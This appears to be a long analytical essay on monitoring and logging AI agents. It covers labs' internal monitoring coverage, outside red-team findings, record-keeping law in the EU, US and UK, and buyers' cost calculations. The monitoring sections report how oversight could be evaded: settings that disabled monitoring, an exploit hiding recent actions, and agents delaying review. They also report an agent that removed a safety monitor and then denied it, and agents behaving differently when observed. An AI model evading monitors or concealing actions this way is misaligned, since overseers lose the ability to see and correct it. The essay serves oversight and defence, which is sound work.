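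Requiring observation is reasonable for Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber, even if nobody knows whether the monitor catches 20% of attacks or 80%. A single successful attack with such a model could do serious damage, and its few users have agreed to scrutiny as part of a special programme. A general model such as Fable 5.2 already blocks many dangerous requests, and far more people use it for ordinary work. A lab that wants to make observation compulsory for such a model should have to show that observation catches something the block misses.

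Anthropic could measure this with text it already holds. It could run its single-request checks and its cross-session monitor over the same 30 days of traffic, have its approved reviewers examine the flags, and publish how many confirmed cases only the second method found. That count would leave out attacks that both methods missed, so the lab would also need to stage some attacks itself. Suppose it hired testers to run 50 multi-session attacks through ordinary business accounts, and the single-request checks caught 30 while the two methods together caught 42. Cross-session monitoring would then have caught 12 more attacks, raising the detection rate by 24 percentage points. Attackers would learn very little if the lab published that figure and the number of honest accounts flagged.

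## Do labs monitor all of their own agents?

Labs do not monitor all of their own agents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had internal agents that their monitors did not cover. Internal deployment means a lab's use of its own models in its research, testing and everyday work. Labs usually deploy their most capable models internally first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also mentions an internal model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that the company has no plans to release.

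The work is often sensitive too. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* points out that labs use unreleased models to write security-critical code and to analyse the results of safety tests. The amount of work also grows every month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once.

### OpenAI's figures

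OpenAI reported in March 2026 that less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic was outside its monitor's coverage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). IT Brief Australia reported that the monitor had checked tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many because OpenAI staff were deliberately provoking the agents, and no real conversation reached the highest severity.

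OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues that outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases.

Outsiders got a closer look in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI with access to its code, its documentation and the monitor's instructions. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, explain that they examined the system as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was already changing it. Bot Mutiny gives their estimates:

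- For internal Codex agents, 99.2% of traffic was eligible for monitoring.
- For all internal agent traffic through the Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for calling its models, the figure was roughly 75% to 94%. It counts only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, and the researchers noted substantial uncertainty in both directions.
- Neither estimate includes agents on a separate research service for running models. The researchers could not establish how much traffic that service carried.
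- At the start of the exercise, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs, although OpenAI told the researchers that it had monitored some training activity between March and June.

"Eligible" means only that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach the monitor. The monitor skipped compaction events, in which the harness summarises the earlier part of a long session, and the researchers estimated that it missed roughly 10% of eligible Codex traffic between May and July as a result. If 99.2% of traffic was eligible and the monitor received 90% of that, it received about 89% of the total, whereas the March figure implies more than 99.9%. The 10% is rough because OpenAI hadn't logged the data needed for a precise estimate. The two figures also cover different months, so the March figure may have been right when OpenAI published it, but it was a poor guide to the monitor's coverage by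 the summer.

The monitor began its review only when the agent handed control back to its user, so an agent could delay review indefinitely by continuing to work. The researchers lacked the access to find out whether any agent had done this.

Some of the findings were reassuring. Information OpenAI showed the researchers suggested that the monitor failed on less than 0.2% of requests, and with a few minor exceptions it received everything the agent had seen. OpenAI's staff had noticed the compaction problem before the exercise and fixed it while the researchers were there. OpenAI has since told METR that it has patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

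### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's monitoring of internal Claude Code use also took place after the agent had acted. Its risk report from early 2026 calls this "offline" monitoring. The report separately lists monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. This can catch a bad change from any harness, but it misses actions that never become code. In another report from early that year, Anthropic said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring.

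According to the August risk report, roughly half of the tokens in agent harnesses passed, at some point, through a monitor that reads both prompts and replies. Further filtering removes likely false alarms and leaves about 50 sessions a week for researchers to read. Anthropic conceded that the monitoring didn't cover all agent use and that there were simple ways to switch it off. It left the details out of the public version to keep them away from search engines and training data. One of the disclosures Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report* is an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

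Anthropic's half and OpenAI's 99.2% measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI monitors twice as much. Anthropic counted the tokens that passed through a monitor, so one long session can outweigh hundreds of short ones. OpenAI's figure covers a single product and counts what *should* have passed through a monitor.

There is no comparable figure for Google DeepMind. GovAI knew of no company besides Anthropic and OpenAI that had published information about its offline monitoring. Google DeepMind may still monitor its agents well. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* recommends assuming that a lab can't see all of its internal use unless it specifically says otherwise. That seems a sensible default for an outsider, though a little unfair to a lab that monitors its agents without publishing information about it.

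### The reasons for the gaps

OpenAI attributed most of its March gap to custom or local deployments. When an employee builds a private harness or runs an agent on their own machine, the central monitor may have nothing to read. A lab can fix much of this by refusing calls from any harness that isn't connected to the monitor, though this can slow researchers who need to try things quickly.

Two internal tools at OpenAI went unmonitored because staff believed they could only read data. Rein and Kaufman found what looked like a simple way to exploit the tools, though they didn't confirm that it worked. Even a truly read-only tool can expose passwords, so the staff's belief was a weak reason not to monitor them.

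Limited capacity is another reason a lab may not monitor all of its agents. A monitor that receives more traffic than it can handle may leave some of it unchecked, which engineers call load shedding. A lab that has to do this can at least skip the sessions with the fewest permissions.

Training runs are harder to monitor, partly because they produce an enormous amount of text. OpenAI monitored some training activity in the spring, which suggests that the volume is manageable, at least for a sample. A lab could also reasonably worry that if the monitor's flags affect the model's reward, the model may learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. This risk is a reason to keep the flags out of the reward, but it doesn't justify leaving the runs unmonitored.

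### How 99% can mislead

Suppose a lab's agents make ten million calls to a model in a week, by four routes. All the figures here are invented.

| Route to the model | Calls | Calls the monitor received | Serious incidents per million calls | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' coding agent | 9,500,000 | 9,500,000 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Automatic code review | 400,000 | 400,000 | 1 | 0.4 |
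| Tests of hacking ability | 90,000 | 0 | 100 | 9 |
| Scripts with administrator access | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

The monitor receives 9.9 million calls, so the lab can truthfully report 99% coverage. But those calls would include just under half of the expected incidents (9.9 of 19.9). Incidents on the two unmonitored routes would probably do more harm. If each did ten times as much harm as an incident on a monitored route, the monitored routes would account for about 9% of the expected harm.

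The incident rates are guesses, but the pattern is plausible. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a research test, while OpenAI's monitors mostly covered employees' coding sessions. AISI writes in its December primer that the more access an agent has and the higher the stakes, the greater the potential harm.

Percentages based on ordinary traffic can also mislead, because an agent that wants to avoid the monitor can move to where it isn't running. A lab with 99% coverage of well-behaved agents may have much less coverage of the agent it is worried about. Rein and Kaufman found two settings that turned off monitoring for new agents and that the agent's own software could control, although the monitor might have caught an agent changing them. They also found an exploit that would have hidden hundreds of recent actions, including the exploit itself. *Agents could have slipped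 past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) describes a separate case in which an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### Measuring coverage

A lab can't work out what share of its agents it monitors without a total, and its monitor can't provide one because it can't detect agents that bypass it. To get a total, the lab could start by listing every server that holds a copy of the model, every login or key that can call it, and every harness that employees have built. The research service whose size METR couldn't determine shows why the total is needed.

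The lab can then count calls at the servers that run the model, since every route ends there, and give each call an identifier. Comparing those identifiers with the ones the monitor received shows how much of each route was actually monitored, after errors, bugs and load shedding. The lab should count tokens as well as calls, because a single call can contain a lot of work. It should also count a call as monitored only if the monitor reads it within a time limit, such as ten minutes, so that an agent that keeps going without handing back control shows up as a gap.

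Matching identifiers shows that the monitor received the text but doesn't show that anyone would have acted on it. To test this, the lab can plant test events on every route without warning the reviewers. A test event could be a harmless command that imitates the theft of a password. If the lab plants 300 on one route and none goes missing, it can be about 95% confident that the true loss rate there is below 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000.

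GovAI asks companies to publish the share of model output they monitor in each type of deployment and the share of planted attacks that reach a human reviewer. Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks get through the later filters. The difference could be large. If a monitor flags 90 of 100 attacks and a filter then discards 40% of those flags as false alarms, reviewers see only 54 of the attacks.

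Publishing the share for each route is better than publishing one weighted score, because the weights would be the lab's own guesses. But the per-route figures would also show an attacker, or a model that later trains on them, which routes are monitored least. A lab could give the exact routes to an outside evaluator and publish only broader categories.

### Claims an outsider can test

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, wants labs to make such assurances testable. Under its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a developer states its safety claims and independent evaluators try to verify or falsify each one. In November, monika_j and Hobbhahn applied this method to monitoring and proposed six claims. The first, on coverage, is that "Monitors are deployed across all internal deployment contexts."

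The word "all" makes this claim easy to test, since a single unmonitored context refutes it. OpenAI's system would have failed in July because of the reinforcement learning runs alone. But the compaction gap would not have refuted the claim, because OpenAI had deployed a monitor on Codex, even though it was missing a tenth of the traffic. A lab could also define its contexts so broadly that unmonitored activity falls within a context that counts as monitored. To find such gaps, evaluators would need the full list of routes and a matching of calls along each one.

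The claim about capability, which follows coverage, is that monitors would detect a "rogue internal deployment", roughly a model running inside the company but outside its developers' control. The next claim is that the monitors are trusted. Labs often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor might share the faults of the agent it checks. The proposal deliberately leaves out sandboxes and other means of containment, so a lab could pass every test and still learn of a break-in too late to stop it.

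### Evaluators inside the company

Nobody can test claims like these from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests have often examined a finished model shortly before release, which can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments or how its staff respond to an alert. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, makes the fuller case for giving independent evaluators much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. Having evaluators work on the premises also allows tighter security than sending sensitive material out.

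GovAI recommends that labs start now with internal agent monitoring, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and the alignment of the models. It wants the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way for evaluators to escalate their findings. The METR exercise supports making the work continuous. Three weeks were enough to find the settings that disabled monitoring, but OpenAI was already replacing the system that the results described.

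That exercise also shows how much the terms affect what the public learns. OpenAI had sole discretion to redact whatever it judged confidential, and METR had no independent right to describe what OpenAI removed. The researchers wrote 61 pages for OpenAI, but the public got a short account.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced a larger programme with the research organisations METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes monitoring systems among its subjects. In Apollo's part, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months inside OpenAI looking at training, testing and internal deployment. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which METR's summer exercise allowed only in part.

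Critics had expected more, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of evaluators and is glad that the programme exists. Its usefulness for measuring coverage depends on whether evaluators can obtain the list of servers and count the calls themselves. If they have to accept the lab's list, they can't check any routes the lab forgot to include.

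AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, argues that progress has outpaced several of the practices labs use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. That supports extending monitoring to training and testing, where OpenAI's coverage was weakest. AISI hopes to work out common good practices with the labs rather than impose requirements, and these practices could later inform formal standards.

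OpenAI presents its pilot programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge of 12 September. The company may be backing away from that pledge, or the pilot may be a first step towards keeping it.

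## When do law and regulation settle the choice?

OpenAI voluntarily lets outsiders examine its monitoring, but the law requires some companies that buy agents to keep records. If a product can't produce the required record of a task, the company can't use it for that task, however cheap or capable it is. Anthropic gave similar advice in March 2026, when it told customers not to use Cowork for regulated work.

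Whether the law settles the choice depends on the task as well as the product. A company may let an agent reconcile invoices in almost any product, provided the company keeps the invoices and the ledger as tax law requires. The same agent may need a much better log if it is asked to rank job applicants or read patients' files.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants and judging whether a person is creditworthy. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An invoice agent normally falls under neither annex.

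Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act prescribes specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* lists these fields as the period of each use, the databases searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match.

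Article 12 doesn't specifically require a company to log an agent's prompts or tool calls. But a log showing only that a tool call succeeded in 40 milliseconds would hardly help anyone spot a risk. For an agent that assesses borrowers, the log would probably have to show at least which data the agent read and what it recommended.

Providers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The duty covers only logs under the provider's control, and other law, especially data protection law, can change the period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same six-month minimum, according to aai-institute's *Record keeping*. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the deployer has to hold the log. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services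 law already requires.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III, but in July the EU postponed them through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I

A system already on the market before the duties start to apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Buying early to rely on this exemption is risky because vendors replace the models inside their agents every few months, and one of those updates could well count as a significant change.

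Under Article 25, a company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by giving a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. For example, if an employer sets up an ordinary office agent to rank CVs, and the vendor never sold it for that purpose, the employer may have to make sure that the agent meets the logging requirements in Article 12. An employer that can't add logging to the product would have to choose another one.

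### Health data in the United States

HIPAA has required logging for two decades. Under the "audit controls" standard of its Security Rule, 45 CFR 164.312(b), hospitals, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them must record and examine activity in any information system that contains or uses electronic patient data.

Suppose a hospital's billing agent opens a patient's record, checks the treatment code and corrects an invoice. The standard covers the harness, because it uses patient data, and the records system it calls. A prompt that names the patient and the treatment is also patient data and needs protection. The standard doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so the hospital could satisfy it by recording which agent opened which record, for which employee and when, without copying the doctor's notes into the log.

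A separate provision requires regular review of audit logs and access reports. In Anthropic's course for administrators, an unread log is a reason to consider leaving the Compliance API off. A hospital can't use that reasoning to avoid logging patient data, because it must both keep the log and read it.

HIPAA requires organisations to keep their Security Rule documentation for six years, but lawyers disagree about whether this includes raw audit logs. A hospital that assumes it does, to be cautious, can't rely on Cowork's transcripts alone, because Anthropic keeps them for at most 30 days under its HIPAA settings.

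A missing contract can rule out a product, however complete its logs are. A vendor that handles patient data for a hospital must first sign a "business associate agreement" accepting HIPAA's duties. An employee's personal account isn't covered by such an agreement, so the employee can't lawfully put patient data into it.

### Orders and messages at a broker-dealer

Broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or themselves, face more specific rules. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep business communications for three years and core records, such as daily lists of trades, for six. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, sets a six-year default for records required by its own rules.

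Suppose a broker types "sell 500 of Ms Lee's shares and let her know" to an agent. The agent looks up the price, places the order and sends an email.

The email is a business communication, whoever drafted it. The order needs its own record, including its terms, time and account. The prompt is harder to classify. Rule 17a-4 covers internal communications, but it was presumably written for people writing to each other. Still, the prompt is the only evidence of what the broker told the agent to sell, so a careful firm would keep it. The price lookup probably needn't be kept unless it forms part of another required record.

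The rules also require a firm to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or in a system with a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. Where applicable, that trail must identify the individual who made the change. If an agent works under the broker's login, the trail could name the broker for changes the agent made and mislead an examiner.

Firms can't simply leave the official copy with an AI vendor, because an outside company that holds required records generally has to give the SEC a written undertaking about access to them. Most firms would find it easier to export the agent's records to an archive whose operator has already given one.

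Between December 2021 and late 2024, the SEC charged more than 100 firms whose staff had discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps, leaving the firms with no record. The penalties totaled over $2 billion. An employee who gives a client's order to an agent through a personal account creates a similar gap in the firm's records.

### What the British regulators published in November

On 19 November 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority published "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to* (2026) reports that these are non-binding and are not part of the regulators' formal expectations. They call for human oversight that is "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes." Reading a log a week after a payment would not meet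 the last of these criteria.

The regulators also warn in the practices that advanced AI can give different results when a firm repeats the same assessment, and they conclude that firms should validate the results. This variation matters for record-keeping too, because a firm can't find out what an agent did in June by running it again in December.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, covers agents specifically. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) gives the fullest account. The regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent, even when another company built it. The firm has to show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported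 on 30 November that the FCA wanted clear limits on agents to protect consumers and had outlined good and poor practice for firms.

The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents. A bank would have to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer consented to and what the agent may do. Agent identifiers would help with the first of these. The bank should also consider whether to accept payments on an agent's instruction at all.

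The expectations Albu describes don't include a log format or a retention period, but a firm would struggle to show that it understands an agent's controls without any record of how they worked. The binding record-keeping duty comes from older rules in the FCA's Handbook, which require records good enough for the FCA to check a firm's compliance. For certain investment business, firms must also keep electronic communications for five years, or seven if the FCA asks. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard similarly says that Britain has no new AI rules and that existing rules apply to AI.

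### Which rules name agents?

The binding duties to keep records were written without agents in mind, and the texts that do discuss agents mostly add no new duty.

| Text | Does it name AI agents? | Is it binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | No | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| HIPAA Security Rule | No | Yes | Records of system activity, and regular review |
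| SEC Rule 17a-4 | No | Yes | Communications for three years, core records for six |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Yes | No | Suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions |
| FCA Handbook | No | Yes | Records that let the FCA check compliance |
| The FCA's November page on agents | Yes | It explains how existing duties apply | Understanding of an agent's autonomy, risks and controls |

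The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes agents because it covers software that works with "varying levels of autonomy". The Digital Omnibus uses the term "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that help the bodies that certify high-risk systems describe their expertise. The code does not specify what an agent must log.

By contrast, Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators amended their guidance on managing risky models so that it "does not apply to generative or agentic AI". If so, a bank loses one source of advice on documenting its agents, but the SEC's rules still apply to its broker-dealer business.

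Extending old rules to agents leaves some uncertainty, as with the broker's prompt, but companies have little room to argue that an agent's work is exempt. If a rule requires a record of every order, the firm needs one whether a person, a script or an agent placed the order.

### Laws that limit the log

A company can also break the law by logging too much. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for its purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It also forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. The chance that prompts might be needed one day is a poor justification for keeping all of them. A European company that accepts Cowork's default of keeping laptop transcripts for six years should be able to explain why it needs them for that long.

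If a law requires a company to keep a log, the GDPR lets it keep the necessary data even if the person concerned asks for its deletion. This exception covers only the data the law requires. For example, a duty to record that an agent opened a customer's file doesn't justify a screenshot of every page in it.

Logs about employees carry a similar risk. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the Lombardy regional government €50,000 after it kept, among other things, staff email metadata for 90 days and web browsing logs for a year. Agent transcripts usually reveal more than either. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read a worker's private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights held that national courts should have asked whether the employer gave notice beforehand and whether it could have used a less intrusive method.

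In Germany, the works council, a body elected by the staff, has a say over any technical system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule even when the employer does not intend to monitor anyone. A German company may therefore have to wait for the works council's agreement before turning on an agent that produces an excellent transcript.

Professional secrecy limits who may hold an agent's log. Section 203 of Germany's criminal code makes it an offence for doctors, lawyers and some others to disclose clients' secrets. They may use outside service providers, but may reveal only what the service requires and must bind the provider to secrecy. Some of those who objected to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule did so because of duties like these. A law firm could often meet such duties by keeping the full record itself and choosing a provider that keeps none.

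### A bank's agent that reads customer files

Suppose a German bank wants an agent to read loan applicants' files and recommend whether to lend. Judging a person's creditworthiness is an Annex III use, so the logging duties will apply to a new system from 2 December 2027. The files contain bank statements, which can reveal payments to a cancer clinic or a trade union.

The bank can meet both sets of duties by recording what the agent did without copying everything it read. If the agent opens a statement, the log stores the document's number, its version and a fingerprint calculated from its contents, but not the clinic's name. An auditor can then fetch the statement from the bank's files and check that it is the one the agent read.

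The periods in the table are one possible choice.

| Part of the record | What the bank keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | Time, model version, tool, document number and version, loan application number, outcome | Until legal claims about the loan decision normally expire |
| Recommendation and final decision | Full text, the employee who decided and any reason for departing from the recommendation | As long as the rest of the loan file |
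| Prompts and tool results | Full text, encrypted, which staff may open only for a complaint or an incident | Six months, unless a case is open |
| Employee's identity | A code, which two people must act together to match to a name | As long as the entry it belongs to |

A lawyer could argue that the log required by Article 12 doesn't include the full prompts, so the bank could delete them before six months. Keeping them for six months is safer until the courts or regulators settle the point. How long to keep the steps depends on the limitation period, which in Germany is ordinarily three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the customer learned of it. The bank would usually keep the steps that led to a refusal in March 2028 until the end of 2031.

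The works council could agree to this log on condition that managers don't use it to rate staff. The bank would also assess the privacy risks in writing before launch, as the GDPR requires for processing likely to create a high risk.

Customers can ask about the log as well. In *Pankki S* (2023), a man who was both a customer and an employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his data. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know the dates and purposes of the searches, but not normally the names of the staff. The German bank should expect similar requests about its agent. Every step in the log carries an application number, so the bank can find the steps that concern a particular customer and explain why the agent opened the file.

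These requirements rule out several products. A personal account gives the bank no log. An agent that exports only tool names and durations doesn't record which documents led to a recommendation. A desktop agent that stores screenshots of every file for years, with no way to shorten the period, fails the GDPR's requirements. The bank could use its own software to call a model through an API, because it would then write the log itself. A vendor's agent could also work if the bank can adjust what it logs and how long the logs are kept.

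If the bank deletes a statement before the log entry that points to it, the fingerprint remains but nobody can see what the agent read. The bank therefore has to set the two deletion dates together.

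## How should an organisation weigh observability when it chooses?

The German bank's legal duties ruled out several products before anyone compared prices. Most tasks carry looser legal duties, so a company can usually choose among several lawful products. It can refuse any product that keeps poor records, weigh the records against price and usefulness, or choose on other grounds and add record-keeping afterwards.

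### Veto, weight or add later

An observability veto suits tasks where the company would have to explain each action afterwards, such as changing a supplier's bank details. It is also hard for an impatient department to bargain away. But a rule against every agent that doesn't produce a transcript would block even one that only summarises meeting notes, and it may lead employees to use AI the company hasn't approved.

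Many purchasing teams give each criterion a weight and add up the scores. Suppose capability counts for 40 points, price for 30 and records for 30. A product with full marks on capability and price but no records gets 70. One that earns 60% on capability and price and 90% on records gets 69. The team would choose the product without records, even though it gave records nearly a third of the weight. A team that uses weighted scores therefore needs to set a minimum standard for records or express their value in money.

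Penn argues in *You Ask, I Answer* that companies lack observability in their agents because they didn't build logging in, and that adding it later is a "relatively straightforward" fix. Gradient Flow's *Are Your AI Agents Flying Blind in Production?* describes two ways to do it. Developers can build in hooks, which are fixed points in the agent's software where they can attach or remove recording without rewriting the agent. Research prototypes such as AgentSight instead record through the operating system, which leaves the agent's code unchanged.

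Both methods require control of the harness or the machine. A company that builds its own agent has that control, but Cowork's customers could not write the missing transcript themselves and had to wait for Anthropic. *Why Observability Is Critical as Enterprises Deploy Agentic AI Across Their Operations*, from India's accountancy body ICAI, recommends building observability in "from day zero". That is good advice for consequential work, because logging added later can't recover earlier actions. A company can reasonably add records later if it is running a short trial of its own agent on work that somebody can check by hand.

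### Syracuse University and Claude Cowork

In its February 2026 review, Syracuse University gave six reasons for keeping Cowork off for everyone, the most critical being the missing logs. On 6 August, Syracuse University (2026) told all faculty and staff that Claude Enterprise users could now have Cowork and Claude Code.

The table lists the six objections alongside later changes that Anthropic's *Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* and Harmonic Security describe. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a file or web page to redirect an agent.

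| Objection in February | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| No audit log or Compliance API coverage | Transcripts of laptop sessions from 11 August | In September, the audit log export still had no Cowork events |
| History stored on the user's computer | Administrators can retrieve transcripts | They can't delete the local history centrally |
| Access to local files | Transcripts show text the agent read through its tools | They miss activity that never reaches Anthropic |
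| Prompt injection | Before safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on Opus 5, against 17.6% on Opus 4.5 | Anthropic still calls the risk "non-zero" |
| One switch for the whole organisation | Access by role from 9 April | Roles decide who gets Cowork more than what it can do |
| Research preview | General availability on 9 April | Nothing |

The new transcripts largely answer the most critical objection, but they may not explain Syracuse's reversal. Glennon's *They're Here! Meet Claude Cowork and Claude Code* tells Syracuse users that Cowork is available only in the desktop app. If Syracuse kept the Enterprise plan's default of no cloud sessions, its first sessions ran on people's own computers. Anthropic did not begin supplying transcripts of such sessions until five days after the university's email. The university may have known the transcripts were coming, or relied on telemetry.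 Syracuse University's *Claude Code and Claude Cowork Now Available* mentions training and guidance on suitable data but does not cite logging as a reason for the change.

The February decision was sensible given the product at the time. Cowork had a single switch for the whole university, so the university couldn't try it on low-stakes work in one department. From April it could have run such a trial, with telemetry as a partial record. A veto with a review date would have prompted the university to reconsider then.

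Syracuse also seems to have applied its standard unevenly. Its February review offered Claude Code as an alternative and described it as "Covered by enterprise audit infrastructure." Yet transcripts of Claude Code sessions on users' machines became available through the Compliance API on the same day as Cowork's. Syracuse may have meant other records, such as telemetry. But if it wanted transcripts, the alternative it offered programmers had much the same gap. A company that rejects a product because of its logs should check the replacement's logs against the same standard.

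Syracuse University users must now watch a training video before they can request Cowork. The university's *Claude, for everyone at Syracuse* tells them to check Cowork's output, approve websites for the browser extension one at a time, and keep the extension away from systems full of student records. Its *AI Data and Privacy* says that the university logs AI interactions but doesn't review individual Claude conversations to improve response quality. Security monitoring is still possible, but logging alone doesn't mean that a person will look at the interactions.

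### A simple calculation

A company can estimate what a better record is worth with this formula:

expected loss = p × L × (1 − c × d × t)

Here p is the chance of a harmful action in a month, and L is the loss if nobody stops it. Coverage, c, is the chance that the action reaches the log. d is the chance that a monitor flags the action once it is logged, and t is the chance that someone then acts in time. Multiplying c, d and t gives the share of harm that the company stops.

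Buyers should measure d where they can, since it varies with the model and the monitor. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using measurements of monitors' performance to decide how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs.

Suppose surface A is more useful and surface B has a better log. The figures below are illustrative, with p = 1% a month, d = 0.7 and t = 0.5 for both surfaces.

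| | Surface A | Surface B |
|---|---|---|
| Value a month | $30,000 | $22,000 |
| Coverage | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Share of harm stopped | 10.5% | 33.25% |
| Expected loss if L is $2 million | $17,900 | $13,350 |
| Value left | $12,100 | $8,650 |
| Expected loss if L is $5 million | $44,750 | $33,375 |
| Value left | −$14,750 | −$11,375 |

A wins if a harmful action would cost $2 million, and B wins if it would cost $5 million. To find the break-even point, divide the $8,000 difference in value by the extra harm that B stops per dollar of L:

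L = 8,000 ÷ (0.01 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.65) ≈ $3.5 million

The 0.65 is the difference in coverage. Below about $3.5 million, A's extra usefulness is worth more than B's better log.

However, both surfaces lose money at $5 million, so the company would do better to use neither. Both start losing money at an L of about $3.3 million, before B overtakes A. On these figures, B is never the best choice for a company that can leave the work to its clerks, which is why a comparison of two products should always include the option of buying neither.

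A faster response would change that, because good coverage is worth much more to a company that can act on an alert. If the company hired someone to watch alerts and raised t from 0.5 to 0.9, B would be worth $1,925 a month at an L of $5 million, before paying that person. A would still lose more than $10,000. The break-even point would fall to just under $2 million.

The least certain input is p, because the published incidents don't give a rate for ordinary office work. The break-even loss would be about $35 million if p were 0.1% a month, and about $1.2 million if it were 3%. A buyer should run the calculation with a low and a high value of p. If the same product comes out ahead both times, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. Otherwise, the buyer could start with tasks where a mistake would cost little.

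The calculation also uses average losses, which is reasonable only if the company can survive the actual loss. At 1% a month, the chance of at least one harmful action in three years is about 30%. A small firm with $1 million in the bank can't absorb a $2 million loss, even if A looks better on average. For that firm, a veto on high-stakes tasks is more sensible than relying on the calculation.

### Three assumptions to test

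The formula uses coverage of activity in place of coverage of harm. Suppose 40% of B's expected harm occurs in the 5% of activity that its log misses. B's useful coverage is then 0.6 instead of 0.95, and the break-even loss more than doubles, to about $7.6 million. *Do AI models want to be monitored?* cites the Hugging Face breach as an example of harm that began outside a monitor's coverage.

Scheduled tasks create a similar risk in an office. Nobody is at the keyboard when they run, yet if they run in the cloud, Anthropic sends only metadata to the customer's telemetry. The Compliance API returns transcripts of Cowork's scheduled runs, but Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says that no part of the API lists the scheduled tasks themselves. A company that wants to know which tasks run unattended has to keep its own list.

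The formula also uses the same p and d for both surfaces, but an agent may act differently when it detects signs of monitoring. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. If monitoring made harmful actions rarer on B, cutting p from 1% to 0.7%, B would be the better choice even at an L of $2 million. If monitoring instead led the agent to hide harmful actions better, cutting d on B from 0.7 to 0.4, A would be the better choice even at an L of $5 million. A buyer can't tell from a vendor's description which effect is larger.

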